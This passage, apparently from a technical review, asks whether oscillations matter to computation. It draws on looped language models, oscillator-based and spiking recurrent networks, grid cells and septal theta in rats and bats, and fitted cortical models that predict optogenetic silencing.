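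One proposed remedy is to vary the number of rounds during training and penalise the largest eigenvalue modulus of the Jacobian. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the looped model Ouro-1.4B dropped 20.47% from its peak performance after eight rounds. The new training reduced the drop to 8.26% and raised the peak by 4.01%. The penalty discourages slow modes whether they rotate, alternate or drift, so these gains could have come without removing any oscillation.

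## Comparing networks that oscillate with networks that do not

The interventions described so far alter a network that already oscillates. Researchers can also compare networks that do the same task, some with an oscillation and some without. If the networks without it do equally well, the task doesn't require it. If they do worse, the lack of oscillation may be the reason, but so may any other difference between the networks.

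### Ten networks with perfect accuracy

Kim's experiment with small looped transformers is a well-controlled comparison because the networks differed only in their random starting weights. On some trials, the evidence for a positive or negative answer disappeared partway through, and the network had to maintain its decision without it.

To classify the networks, Kim followed the fixed point for one decision while increasing the evidence for the other. With the evidence disappearing on half of the trials, ten sets of starting weights produced four types of network:

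| Type | Networks | Fate of the fixed point for the disfavoured decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fold | 5 | It meets an unstable fixed point and both disappear |
| Neimark–Sacker | 1 | It remains but loses stability, and the state keeps moving within a limited region |
| Rigid | 1 | It stays stable over the whole range of evidence tested |
| Monostable | 3 | The network has only one stable fixed point, so there is no rival to lose |

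The type depended much more on the starting weights than on the details of the task. Across fifteen networks, Kim varied how often the evidence disappeared but kept the starting weights the same, and the type changed only twice. The type also emerged early, with eight of the ten networks reaching their final type by training step 250. The training error still fell 4- to 24-fold after the type was established.

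All ten networks were perfectly accurate and only the tenth rotates, so the task does not require rotation. The tenth network might still depend on it, because its weights developed together with its dynamics.

There is still some reason to doubt that the rotation helps the tenth network change its decision. The old fixed point lost stability when the contrary evidence reached 0.0386, but the state did not leave the region until the evidence was about 29% stronger. At evidence levels between these two, the state kept moving for as long as Kim ran the network, up to 250,000 steps, so the rotation did not by itself carry it to the other decision.

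The type of network had a clearer effect on computing time. Near a fold, the state's position $u$ along its slowest direction approximately follows

$$u' = u + g\varepsilon + bu^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the distance past the fold, and $g$ and $b$ are positive numbers that Kim calculated from the trained network. Just past the fold there is no fixed point left, but near $u = 0$ the state moves by only about $g\varepsilon$ per step, so it lingers. If the steps are small enough to treat as continuous, the time it takes to get away is

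$$\tau = \int_0^\infty \frac{du}{g\varepsilon + bu^2} = \frac{\pi}{2\sqrt{gb\,\varepsilon}}.$$

A problem a quarter as far from the fold therefore takes twice as long. If the problems are spread evenly over a range of distances, the share still undecided after $N$ steps falls as $1/N^2$. After ten times as many steps as the easiest problem needs, 1% should still be undecided. Kim measured between 0.70% and 1.10% in seven fold networks.

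This law does not apply to the rotating network, because its fixed point never disappears. Kim found no comparable rule for that network. The rotation coincides with less predictable computing time but no loss of accuracy, though with only one such network, this result is only suggestive.

The differences would have been hard to see in a network at rest. Kim measured how much of the Jacobian at the resting state was rotational, and the ranges for fold and Neimark–Sacker networks overlapped. Sorting networks by resting rotation could easily have put some in the wrong group.

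### A cycle that comes from the order of the layers

Looped language models allow a similar comparison on a larger scale. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, studied four and report that many looped models follow "constant cyclic trajectories". They do not use this phrase to mean oscillation.

The repeated block in these models contains several layers, and each layer changes the state. Suppose the first of two layers adds 3 to the state and the second halves the result. If the state starts at 3, it is 6 after the first layer and 3 after the second, in every round through the block. A plot with one point per layer therefore alternates between 6 and 3, while a plot with one point per round is flat.

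A full round turns $z$ into $0.5(z+3)$, whose only eigenvalue is 0.5, so the loop has no oscillatory mode. The general argument is just as short. Let $B_1$ be the first layer and $R$ all the later ones, and suppose that a full round leaves the state $x$ unchanged:

$$R(B_1(x)) = x.$$

Applying $B_1$ to both sides gives

$$B_1(R(B_1(x))) = B_1(x),$$

so the state after the first layer also returns to the same value every round. The same reasoning works for each later layer. The "cycle" is a series of different resting points, one per layer, and any network with more than one layer in its loop can have it.

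### How often tokens orbit

Blayney and colleagues ran four models for 128 rounds on 256 school maths problems from GSM8K to see whether their states kept changing from one round to the next. The states of Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of Llama settled quickly, while those of Ouro kept drifting.

They then counted the orbits that Huginn's developers first saw in plots of individual tokens. For each token in the GSM8K test set, they compared the state after every round with the last one, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction. They counted a token as settled if the similarity was at least 0.95 in 90% of the rounds. They counted any other token as an orbit if the similarity rose and fell by at least 0.05 over two or more cycles. The remaining tokens drifted steadily or fit none of these patterns.

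The results for Huginn depended on the text that came before the problem:

| Text before the problem | Tokens that did not settle | Problems with at least one such token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 0.76% |
| Short maths instruction | 0.01% | 0.45% |
| Long description of a persona | 0.14% | 2.81% |
| Padding as long as the persona text | 0.05% | 0.83% |

Huginn's developers happened to make their plots from the long persona text, where orbits are most common. The text's length doesn't fully explain why, since padding of the same length produced fewer orbits. In the looped Llama, almost every token settled.

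Blayney and colleagues chose their thresholds by inspecting trajectories, and warn that the exact percentages depend on them. Tokens in small orbits can also count as settled. For example, suppose a state moves in a circle whose plane is perpendicular to the line from the origin to the circle's centre. If the radius is 16% of the centre's distance from the origin, even states on opposite sides of the circle have a similarity of 0.95, so the token counts as settled. The figures therefore show that large orbits are rare, but they don't establish that nearly every token comes to rest.

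Even so, large orbits can't be essential to how Huginn solves maths problems in general, because more than 97% of the problems had none under any of the four conditions. They might still matter for the few problems where they occur. Testing this would require stopping the orbit and checking whether the answer changes.

Blayney and colleagues examined whether orbits disturb the "stages of inference", in which some layers mix information between words and others refine the prediction. They used three measures of how Huginn's layers distributed their attention on the problem with the largest orbit. The share of attention heads that focused on the first token varied somewhat as the state moved around the orbit, but the other two measures hardly changed.

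This suggests that the model's general organisation does not depend on whether every token settles. But it is weak evidence about the orbit, because the measures average over many heads and tokens. One circling token in a long problem would barely affect them, even if it changed the answer.

### Stability is not the same as the absence of oscillation

Blayney and colleagues also trained small versions of Parcae that differed in how much of the old state they carried forward. Their update has the form

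$$x_{t+1} = \rho\,x_t + Be + R(x_t, e),$$

where $e$ is the input, $B$ is a matrix that feeds it in and $R$ stands for the nonlinear layers. The researchers fixed $\rho$ at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. During training, the models ran for an average of eight rounds and never more than 16.

When the model with $\rho = 1$ ran for longer than in training, its state kept growing, its predictions got worse, and its stages of inference drifted. With $\rho = 0.25$, the predictions remained steady, and so did the stages, which the researchers followed for 128 rounds. The models differed only in $\rho$, so the experiment gives good evidence that stability helps a model run for longer than it did in training.

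But a positive $\rho$ can only stretch or shrink the old state, not rotate it or reverse its sign, so the experiment compares growth with decay rather than networks that oscillate with networks that do not. When Ouro fails to settle, its state also drifts rather than orbits. And a model can oscillate while it settles, as FPRM does when its state jumps back and forth across a solution.

A similar experiment could test oscillation by replacing $\rho$ with a rotation. For instance, one model could halve the old state at each round, and another could halve it and also rotate pairs of coordinates by 30 degrees, so that the part carried forward fades equally fast in both. The nonlinear layers could still add or cancel a rotation, so researchers would have to check the eigenvalues of the whole update after training.

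Random starting weights matter here too. Before any training, some 16-layer versions of one architecture oscillated while others with the same design settled.

### Networks made of oscillators

Instead of waiting for training to produce oscillations, researchers can build them in. Effenberger, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *The functional role of oscillatory dynamics in neocortical circuits*, did so because it is difficult to remove an oscillation selectively from a brain. In their harmonic oscillator recurrent network (HORN), every unit behaves like a weight on a spring with friction. Carvalho, Ulmann and colleagues (2025), in *An analog-electronic implementation of a harmonic oscillator recurrent neural network*, give the equation for one unit as

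$$\ddot x + 2\gamma\dot x + \omega^2 x = F.$$

Here $x$ is the unit's activity, $\dot x$ and $\ddot x$ are its first and second time derivatives, $\omega$ is the natural frequency, $\gamma$ is the damping, and $F$ is the combined input from the stimulus and the other units.

Without input, the activity is a combination of terms $e^{st}$, with

$$s = -\gamma \pm \sqrt{\gamma^2 - \omega^2}.$$

If $\gamma$ is smaller than $\omega$, the square root is imaginary and the unit rings like a struck bell. At $\gamma = \omega$, which is critical damping, the ringing stops. With much stronger damping, one of the two terms disappears almost at once, and the rest of the motion approximately follows

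$$\dot x \approx -\frac{\omega^2}{2\gamma}x + \frac{F}{2\gamma}.$$

Changing one number turns HORN's oscillators into leaky integrators, units that add up their input while the effect of older input gradually fades. The connections stay the same, which makes HORN unusually suitable for comparing networks that oscillate with networks that do not.

The main test was recognising handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel images. The network received one pixel per step, row by row, and had to name the digit after all 784. Effenberger and colleagues trained networks with many combinations of frequency and damping. Low damping usually gave the best accuracy, and accuracy dropped once the damping passed the critical value.

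The researchers also compared HORNs with other recurrent networks that had about the same number of trainable parameters, either 2,500 or 10,000, using ten networks of each kind. HORNs learned faster and tolerated noise better, and their advantage in accuracy was largest in small networks. Singer and Effenberger (2025), in *Oscillations in Natural Neuronal Networks*, say that the gains were sometimes "orders of magnitude". When the researchers added noise to the images, the accuracy of HORNs declined gradually, and the networks performed well when the noise in testing differed from the noise in training.

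In another experiment, a HORN with 196 units received the whole image in a single step, then ran for 150 steps without input before classifying the digit. It identified about 90% of the digits correctly, with or without shuffled pixels. No rhythm in the input could explain the network's activity, so its own waves must have carried the information. This shows that oscillators can perform the task, but it doesn't rule out that integrators could too.

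### What else changes with the damping

Damping affects how long a unit retains its input as well as whether it oscillates. The best natural frequency for the digits was about $2\pi/28$, or 0.224 radians per step. With a damping of 0.01, a unit at this frequency oscillates with a period of 28 steps, and its swings take 100 steps to shrink to 37% of their original size. The corresponding time is only four or five steps at critical damping and about 17 at twice the critical damping.

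Removing the oscillation in this way can therefore shorten a unit's memory more than twentyfold, in a task where the first pixels arrive hundreds of steps before the answer. The drop in accuracy beyond critical damping might come from the lost memory rather than the lost oscillation. Connections between units can also maintain information, so the network's memory may shorten less than the unit's, but the comparison does not separate the effect of losing memory from the effect of losing oscillation.

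The comparison with other kinds of network has a different problem. An oscillator needs two numbers to describe its state, its activity and its rate of change, whereas a leaky integrator needs one. Networks with equal numbers of trainable parameters can therefore carry different amounts of information from step to step. For the networks with about 2,500 parameters, the difference was large:

| Network | Units | Numbers carried to the next step |
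|---|---|---|
| HORN | 43 | 86 |
| Leaky integrators | 43 | 43 |
| GRU | 25 | 25 |
| LSTM | 22 | 44 |

The second number might be useful even if it never produced an oscillation, for example by letting a unit combine a fast response with a slow one. The experiment that varied the damping avoids this problem because strongly damped HORNs also have two numbers per unit, but it has the problem with memory instead.

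Tuning is another concern. The best frequency matches a peculiarity of the task. The images are 28 pixels wide, so a vertical stroke appears in the input as a pulse every 28 steps, and a unit tuned to that period resonates with it. A network of leaky integrators also did well in some cases after the researchers optimised its settings. Effenberger and colleagues attribute this to a feature it shares with the oscillating network. At each step, both networks add a change to the old state instead of computing the state afresh, which helps learning signals survive.

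However, tuning cannot account for all of HORN's success. The researchers also searched for good settings for the other architectures. In addition, they built HORNs whose units varied in frequency and damping, and these matched the tuned networks on the ordinary images without a precise setting. The mixed networks did better than the tuned ones when a fixed shuffle of the pixels removed the regular 28-step pattern.

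The benefit also depends on the kind of oscillation. When all the units in a HORN have identical settings, they oscillate largely in step before training and become less synchronised as the network learns. In two-layer HORNs, performance dropped when both layers had the same preferred frequency, and one such network failed to learn the task.

Replacing every oscillator with two non-rotating units that decay at the same rate would be more informative. For example, a lightly damped unit that rotates about 13 degrees per step with a modulus of 0.99 would become two separate values that each keep 99% of their size per step. This would remove only the rotation, leaving the number of state variables and the decay rate unchanged. Lahoti and colleagues made a somewhat similar comparison when they removed the rotations from Mamba-3, but they used arithmetic tasks, some of which require a cycle, whereas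 digit recognition does not.

### Better learning or better computing

Effenberger and colleagues kept the same damping during training and testing, so their comparison can't show whether oscillations help during training, afterwards, or both. Oscillations might improve how the network processes input. They might also help learning signals travel through time, as in the theory of Park and colleagues, and the trained network might then no longer need them. Effenberger and colleagues suggest that oscillations modulate the learning signals.

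One way to separate these effects is to leave the connections between units at their random starting values and train only a readout, so that no learning signal has to travel back through the recurrent steps. Effenberger and colleagues report that HORNs with varied frequencies work well when trained this way, which makes it more plausible that the oscillations also help at run time. The right comparison would be with integrators that have equally long memories.

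Another way is to increase the damping after training. This would have the usual problem with changing a finished network, which is that the network has adapted to its oscillations. Carvalho and colleagues showed how sensitive a readout can be to small differences in the motion. They trained a HORN with four units on a digital computer and then rebuilt it with analog electronics. The voltages followed the digital version well in most test cases, but with the original readout, the analog network gave the same answer as the digital one only 28.39% of the time. After they trained a new readout on the analog activity, performance recovered to the digital level.

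The oscillations therefore still carried the information, although the old readout could no longer use it. If changing a network's damping lowered its accuracy, retraining the readout would show whether the information had disappeared or only changed form.

Singer and Effenberger conclude from the HORN results that oscillations in the brain are functionally relevant and not a side effect. The simulations support the more modest claim that a network built from oscillators can make good use of oscillations. They provide less evidence about unplanned oscillations. Effenberger and colleagues argue that ordinary training has difficulty exploiting these because weight changes easily disrupt them. If they are right, HORN's advantages may not extend to the unplanned oscillations in models such as FPRM or Huginn. But the argument can't hold for every network, since Pals and colleagues' networks learned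 to store a memory in the phase of an oscillation that nobody had built in.

### Equal accuracy with fewer oscillating units

A comparison of spiking networks, whose artificial neurons communicate by brief pulses, suggests the opposite. In *Conductance-based reversal potentials in spiking recurrent neural networks enhance energy efficiency*, Rodrigues, Gasco-Galvez and Vinck (2026) trained such networks to recognise spoken digits in English and German, with 20 possible answers.

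Each neuron has a voltage $h$ and a slower adaptation variable $w$ that opposes it. Between spikes, they follow

$$h' = \alpha h + (1-\alpha)(I - w), \qquad w' = \beta w + a h',$$

where $I$ is the input. The voltage raises $w$, which later pulls the voltage down, so the pair can ring much like an oscillator in HORN.

The study compared three designs. The baseline had no restrictions on its connections. In the Dale network, each neuron either excited all its targets or inhibited all of them, following a rule from biology called Dale's law. The third design added reversal potentials, which are voltages at which an input loses its effect. For instance, an excitatory input weakens as the receiving neuron's voltage approaches the excitatory reversal potential.

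Rodrigues and colleagues trained five networks of each design, with one or two hidden layers. The table gives their averages:

| Hidden layers | Design | Accuracy | Share of oscillatory units | Energy measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | 92.36% | 0.85 | 1,065 |
| 1 | Dale | 90.78% | 0.85 | 807 |
| 1 | Dale with reversal potentials | 92.25% | 0.27 | 340 |
| 2 | Baseline | 89.35% | 0.87 | 819 |
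| 2 | Dale | 90.06% | 0.87 | 623 |
| 2 | Dale with reversal potentials | 91.87% | 0.42 | 306 |

Among the one-layer networks, the one that oscillated much less was more accurate than the Dale network but only as accurate as the baseline. Among the two-layer networks, the design with fewer oscillatory units outperformed both of the others. Good performance on this task therefore did not require a strong tendency to oscillate.

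The fall in the share of oscillatory units follows from the equations. With reversal potentials, the input contains a term $-Jh$, where $J$ measures the total strength of the signals arriving from other neurons. While the eigenvalues are complex, their modulus is

$$|\lambda| = \sqrt{\beta\,[\alpha - (1-\alpha)J]},$$

so stronger incoming signals make the ringing die away faster. Taking the average trained values for one layer ($\alpha = 0.894$, $\beta = 0.992$ and $a = 0.405$), the modulus is 0.94 when $J = 0$ and 0.82 when $J = 2$. Once $J$ exceeds about 2.6, the eigenvalues become real and the neuron stops ringing altogether.

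The result is a less complete counterexample than these shares suggest, because Rodrigues and colleagues calculated them from the signals that neurons received while the network was running. With no incoming signals, the networks with reversal potentials had more oscillatory units than the other designs. Training therefore produced neurons that can oscillate but stop when they are receiving signals, and their oscillation during quiet periods might still matter.

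Reversal potentials also do more than suppress oscillations. They keep voltages within a limited range, which may improve the learning signals, and they let inhibition divide a neuron's response instead of just subtracting from it. Either effect could have raised accuracy enough to hide a loss from reduced oscillation.

The study is still useful for interpreting HORN, because every design had the second state variable and nearly the same trained values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Rodrigues and colleagues point out that it is generally unclear whether networks of oscillators do well because they oscillate or because each unit has a second variable. In their networks, much of the oscillation disappeared while the second variable remained, and accuracy was no lower than the baseline's. This favours the second variable as the explanation, at least for this task, though only an experiment that changed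 nothing but the oscillation could confirm it.

### Switching on a rhythm after training

In *Oscillations in an artificial neural network convert competing inputs* (2024), Duecker, Idiart and colleagues added a rhythm to a small network only after training it, so the rhythm could not have helped it learn. They trained the network, without internal dynamics, to recognise the letters A, E and T by showing it one letter at a time in one quadrant of an image. It learned to classify single letters correctly, but when two appeared together, its output was a mixture.

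Without changing the weights, the researchers then gave each hidden unit an activity $h$ that changed over time:

$$\tau_h\dot h = -h + \sigma\left(\frac{z - r - A(t) + h}{s}\right), \qquad \tau_r\dot r = -r + c h.$$

Here $z$ is the unit's input, and $\sigma$ is a steep curve that turns the unit almost fully on or off. The term $r$ is refraction, which builds up while the unit is active and then shuts it down, and $s$ and $c$ are constants. $A(t)$ is an inhibitory sine wave at ten cycles per second, modelled on the brain's alpha rhythm.

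With these additions, the network output the two letters one after the other within each cycle. When the inhibition starts to weaken, the units with the strongest input become active first. Refraction then silences them, and as the inhibition weakens further, the units for the other letter can become active.

Both versions have the same weights, so the changed output must come from the dynamics at run time. This is a cleaner comparison than training separate networks with and without oscillations. The network had already classified single letters correctly without the dynamics, and adding them gave it a new ability. The experiment therefore shows that the dynamics can be useful, but not that the original task needed them.

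The output design also helped create the problem that the rhythm solved. The network's three outputs are probabilities that add up to 1, so two letters cannot both score close to 1 at the same time. A network with a separate yes-or-no output for each letter might be able to indicate both at once, without alternating between them.

The complete dynamic network adds both refraction and an inhibitory rhythm, so comparing it with the original network tests the two together. With a strong enough input, refraction alone made a unit switch on and off about ten times per second, and the external rhythm mainly kept the units at a common frequency. To isolate the inhibitory rhythm, an experimenter would keep the refraction and replace $A(t)$ with its average value. The units could then still oscillate, but without a shared external rhythm. If the letters still took turns, the network would need some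 alternation between the units, but not an external rhythm.

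## Silencing experiments in brains and in models fitted to recordings

An experimenter can replace a rhythm in a simulation with its average value and change nothing else, but the usual method in a brain is to silence the neurons that drive the rhythm, which also stops everything else those neurons do. The best-known dispute over a silencing experiment concerns grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that each fire whenever an animal reaches one of many places arranged in a hexagonal grid. While a rat moves about, its entorhinal cortex shows a strong theta rhythm of roughly 6 to 10 Hz, and most grid cells fire in time with it.

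### Why the grid seemed to need theta

One influential theory derives the grid from the rhythm. In the oscillatory interference model, as *Network mechanisms of grid cells* describes it, a cell combines a theta oscillation of nearly constant frequency with others whose frequency depends on how fast the animal moves in a preferred direction. A simple version gives one of these the frequency

$$f = f_0 + \beta v,$$

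where $f_0$ is the constant frequency, $v$ is the speed in the preferred direction and $\beta$ is a constant. Suppose $f_0$ is 8 Hz and $\beta$ is 0.02 cycles per centimetre. For a rat running at 20 centimetres per second, $f$ is 8.4 Hz, so the two oscillations come back into step every 2.5 seconds, or every 50 centimetres. At half the speed they take 5 seconds, which is again 50 centimetres. The oscillations therefore line up along parallel bands in the room, whatever the rat's speed. Oscillations with preferred directions 60 degrees apart give bands that cross in a hexagonal pattern, and the cell fires at the crossings.

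Rival models produce the grid through the connections between cells and do not require theta. Researchers tested whether the grid in rats depends on theta by silencing the medial septum, a region that paces the rhythm. In *The Spatial Periodicity of Grid Cells Is Not Sustained During Reduced Theta Oscillations* (2011), Koenig and colleagues infused the septum with the anaesthetic lidocaine. Theta weakened and the grid patterns vanished, but hippocampal place cells, which typically fire in a single place, kept more of their spatial pattern. Brandon and colleagues found a similar loss of the grid that year with muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons.

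Bats gave the opposite result. Yartsev, Witter and Ulanovsky (2011), in *Grid cells without theta oscillations in the entorhinal cortex of bats*, recorded 70 neurons in Egyptian fruit bats crawling around a box. Twenty-five were grid cells, and 24 of those showed no theta rhythm in their firing. Theta appeared in the local electrical field only in bouts that rarely lasted more than a second and came 37 seconds apart on average. Excluding data from these bouts did not significantly change any cell's grid.

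### A rhythm too faint to detect

Barry, Bush and colleagues (2012), in *Models of grid cells and theta oscillations*, objected that the bats might have had a rhythm that the recordings could not reveal. The bats crawled at 3.7 centimetres per second, compared with 17.6 for the rats in the team's own data, and the bats' grid cells fired about a tenth as often. A cell that rarely fires twice within a few hundred milliseconds gives little evidence of an 8 Hz rhythm. Theta was detectable in 58% of the rat cells in the original data, in 14% after the team randomly discarded spikes to match the bats' firing rates, and in 2% when they also kept only the periods of slow movement.

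The dispute depends on which of these figures is the right comparison. In the reply printed with *Models of grid cells and theta oscillations*, Yartsev and colleagues point out that the interference model needs every grid cell to follow theta. Among rat cells that did, theta remained detectable at the bats' firing rates in about 24% (14 of 58). At that rate, six of the 25 bat cells should have shown theta, and one or none would show it only about 1% of the time. If the 2% figure is right, finding theta in one of 25 cells is not surprising.

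Yartsev and colleagues reject the 2% figure because 3.7 centimetres per second is active movement for a bat but near-immobility for a rat, and rats have little theta when they stand still. This is a good argument, since selecting periods with little theta is bound to make theta hard to find. But Barry and colleagues also simulated the interference model at low firing rates, and its theta became undetectable too. The 25 cells, which had low firing rates, were therefore weak evidence for rejecting the whole class of models.

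Eliav, Geva-Sagiv and colleagues (2018), in *Nonoscillatory Phase Coding and Synchronization in the Bat Hippocampal Formation*, addressed the low firing rates by adding 44 hippocampal interneurons, which fire very often, and by recording during flight as well as crawling. They applied two tests for any rhythm between 1 and 20 Hz. None of 166 bat cells passed both, compared with 273 of 409 rat cells. The objection about firing rates therefore looks weak for the hippocampus. It is a little stronger for the grid cells, because there were still only 25, all recorded during crawling.

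The same study found that bat neurons coordinate their timing without a rhythm. The electrical field in the bats' brains rises and falls irregularly. Eliav and colleagues defined its phase as running from 0 to 360 degrees between one trough and the next, however long that took. By this measure, 44% of the main hippocampal cells and 20% of the grid cells tended to fire at a particular phase. Some place cells also fired at earlier and earlier phases as the bat crossed the area where they were active, an effect called phase precession that is also seen in rats. A rat's theta may therefore be useful because it makes neurons fire together, and its regularity may be incidental.

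### What else the septum supplies

Silencing the septum weakens theta, but it also reduces grid cells' firing. Yartsev and colleagues note that in the two rat experiments, firing rates fell by more than 40% on average, and in many cases to a third or a fifth of their original level. Removing a major input can push a network into a different regime, so models without theta also predict that the grid could disappear. According to *Impaired speed encoding and grid cell periodicity in a mouse model*, the septum also controls inputs that carry information about speed, and silencing either the anterior thalamus or the hippocampus disrupts the grid as well. *During hippocampal inactivation, grid cells maintain synchrony* (2019) reports that the cells stay coordinated with one another even when silencing the hippocampus destroys their spatial pattern. The grid is evidently easy to disrupt, so its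 loss is weak evidence for any particular cause.

Pilly and Grossberg (2013), in *How reduction of theta rhythm by medial septum inactivation may covary*, propose that the cause is a loss of acetylcholine, a signalling chemical that the septum supplies, and that theta declines alongside it. Carpenter, Burgess and Barry (2017), in *Modulating medial septal cholinergic activity reduces medial entorhinal theta frequency*, altered the activity of the septal cells that release acetylcholine in mice. Theta slowed, but the grid was unaffected. This counts a little against the acetylcholine explanation, though changing the cells' activity is milder than silencing the whole septum. It does not count against interference, because if every oscillation slows by the same amount, $f - f_0$ is still $\beta v$ and the bands stay where they were.

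The most informative experiment changed the rhythm without silencing its source. In *Optogenetic pacing of medial septum parvalbumin-positive cells disrupts temporal but not spatial firing*, Lepperød, Christensen and colleagues (2021) made the main inhibitory cells of the rat septum respond to light, then drove them with light pulses at 11 or 30 Hz. The natural theta peak shrank from 6.3 times the power at neighbouring frequencies to 0.23 times during 11 Hz pacing and 0.05 times during 30 Hz pacing. Nine of 63 grid cells showed phase precession before the 11 Hz pacing, and none did during it. The grid patterns remained, and neither their regularity nor the cells' average firing rates changed significantly.

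By contrast, *Optogenetic silencing of medial septal GABAergic neurons disrupts grid cell spatial and temporal coding* (2024) reports that silencing the septum's inhibitory neurons disrupts the grid pattern. Because the light acted on overlapping groups of cells in the two experiments, the results suggest that the grid needs those cells to be active but not to fire at the theta frequency. Silencing the cells is like deleting an oscillating unit, and pacing them is like holding the unit at its average, except that pacing replaces one rhythm with another. Pacing therefore can't show whether the grid would survive with no rhythm. Lepperød and colleagues acknowledge that their strong, regular pulses were unnatural and suggest varying the intervals between them. Irregular pulses at the same average rate would be a much better test of whether the grid needs a rhythm.

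Pacing also abolished the relation between running speed and theta frequency, which the brain uses to measure distance according to the interference model. A weaker form of the model could still be true. Barry and colleagues suggest that interference sets up the grid in a new place, and learned associations with the surroundings then maintain it. Theta would then be necessary for learning the grid but not for using it. An experimenter could test this by pacing the septum from the moment a rat first enters an unfamiliar room and checking whether a grid forms.

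Rats may also depend on theta more than bats do. *Theta Oscillations Gate the Transmission of Reliable Sequences* presents a model in which weak inputs need theta to produce reliable activity but strong ones do not, and suggests that bats may have the stronger inputs. If so, bats would show that not every grid needs continuous theta, but a rat's brain could still depend on it.

It is fairly safe to say that a grid does not require continuous theta, and likely that an established grid in a rat does not require theta's natural frequency. Theta may matter more for how the animal uses its map. Lepperød and colleagues cite two experiments that left place cells intact but impaired behavior. Pacing theta impaired mice's memory in a maze, and a drug that disinhibited the septum impaired rats' navigation. *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation* simulates another possible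 role, in which the position represented by the grid cells sweeps to the left and right of the animal in time with theta. When the model loses its septal rhythm and its cells adapt only weakly, the sweeps stop but the represented position still follows the animal. An experimenter who looked only at the grid could miss such effects.

### Testing fitted networks on circuits with known wiring

Because brains are hard to edit, researchers also train recurrent networks to reproduce recordings and then experiment on the networks. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such networks respond to silencing as the original circuit does.

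They begin with a small example that shows why recordings may not be enough. Two brain areas, A and B, are either both active or both silent. In a feedforward circuit, an outside input activates A with probability $p_0$, and A always activates B. In a recurrent circuit, each area has its own input, which arrives with probability

$$p_1 = 1 - \sqrt{1-p_0},$$

and either area activates the other. Both areas stay silent only if both inputs fail, which has probability $(1-p_1)^2 = 1-p_0$, the same as in the feedforward circuit. No amount of recording can tell the circuits apart. But if $p_0$ is 50%, silencing B leaves A active on 50% of trials in the feedforward circuit and only 29% in the recurrent one.

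For the main test, Sourmpis and colleagues built two simulated reference circuits of this kind, each with 250 spiking neurons per area. The two circuits had almost the same activity, and both responded to a stimulus on about half of the trials. A trial counted as a hit if area A fired at more than 8 Hz on average. They then trained networks on 1,000 trials from each circuit without giving them its wiring. The standard network had smooth units that could all connect to one another, with weights of either sign. The biologically informed network had spiking units that obeyed Dale's law, inhibitory connections only within each area, and a bias towards sparse connections between areas.

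To silence area B, the researchers excited its inhibitory neurons for 40 milliseconds around the stimulus. This lowered the hit rate by 3 percentage points in the recurrent reference circuit and did not change it in the feedforward one, where B has no connections back to A. In the standard fitted networks, every trial became a hit. Averaged over both circuits, and over silencing and activating B, the standard networks' predictions of the change were off by 48.5 percentage points and the biological networks' by 7. The biological networks are clearly better, but their 7-point error is less impressive given that, for silencing alone, a guess of "no change" would have been off by only 3 points in the recurrent circuit and 0 in the feedforward one.

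Sourmpis and colleagues also removed the biological features one at a time. The table gives the distance between the fitted and true activity in area A, where lower is better:

| Fitted network | Feedforward, undisturbed | Feedforward, B perturbed | Recurrent, undisturbed | Recurrent, B perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.16 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| Biological | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
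| Without Dale's law | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 2.21 |
| With long-range inhibition | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 1.19 |
| Without spikes | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Without sparseness | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The standard network fitted the undisturbed activity best but was among the worst once the researchers perturbed B. Dale's law and local inhibition helped most because this intervention uses simulated light to excite inhibitory neurons, so a prediction depends on what those neurons do to their targets. Without Dale's law, a unit representing an inhibitory neuron may excite other units, and an attempt to silence an area can activate it. Spikes and sparse connections did not reliably improve the predictions. Some of the perturbed results varied a lot between training runs, particularly the 1.37 for the network without sparseness, so the exact ranking of the variants is uncertain.

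### Predicting the behaviour of mice

The researchers then fitted networks of 1,500 units to recordings from six cortical areas of mice. If the mice felt a touch on a whisker, they had to wait a second for a sound and then lick a spout. In separate sessions, experimenters had silenced one area at a time, during the touch, the delay or the response, and measured how often the mice licked. Training did not use these results.

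The standard networks mispredicted the change in licking by 21 percentage points on average, and the biological networks by 16. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.014) but much smaller than in the simulated circuits. The biological networks predicted the effects well for three areas and underestimated them for the other three. Sourmpis and colleagues set the strength of the simulated light to match the mice's licking as closely as possible, so the predictions partly depended on the results they were tested against. Again, the standard networks had fitted the undisturbed recordings better.

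### What a fitted rhythm can show

The same argument applies to rhythms, although none of these circuits was built to oscillate. Reproducing a rhythm is no evidence that it has the same cause in the model as in the brain. Suppose two areas oscillate together at 8 Hz. One area might generate the rhythm and pass it to the other, the two might generate it jointly, or an unrecorded third area might drive both. Networks with any of these arrangements could fit the recordings, much as oscillators and simple sequences of activity could both produce rotations like those in motor cortex. A network trained only on entorhinal recordings might generate theta by itself, although in a rat the septum paces it.

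The same applies to lesions in the model. If silencing the model's rhythm destroys its grid, the model needs the rhythm, but the brain might still work without it. The result is evidence about the brain only if the model also predicts the results of experimental interventions in the tissue. Effenberger and colleagues proposed their networks of oscillators as a substitute for such experiments, but these networks have the same limitation.

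Simulated networks have large experimental advantages over tissue. Sourmpis and colleagues ran a simulated trial twice with the same random noise, and silencing the whisker area in one of the runs turned a hit into a miss. Nobody can repeat a trial on a mouse with the same neural noise, so animal experiments have to compare averages over many trials. An experimenter can also record every unit in a simulation, and so check that a rhythm has stopped.

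Sourmpis and colleagues could even calculate which units to disturb. If $Y$ is the total movement of the simulated jaw and $\Delta u_i^t$ is a small extra input to unit $i$ at time $t$, then

$$\Delta Y \approx \sum_{i,t}\frac{dY}{du_i^t}\,\Delta u_i^t.$$

The derivatives come from the same calculation that trains the network. Stimulating the 20 units with the highest derivatives for a tenth of a second increased the movement, and stimulating the 20 with the lowest reduced it. The researchers propose using derivatives from a fitted network to choose targets in a living brain, but so far they have tried this only with a second simulated network in place of the brain.

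The septal experiments already provide a demanding test for a fitted model of grid cells. The model's grid pattern should break down when its septal input is silenced but persist when that input arrives at 30 Hz.
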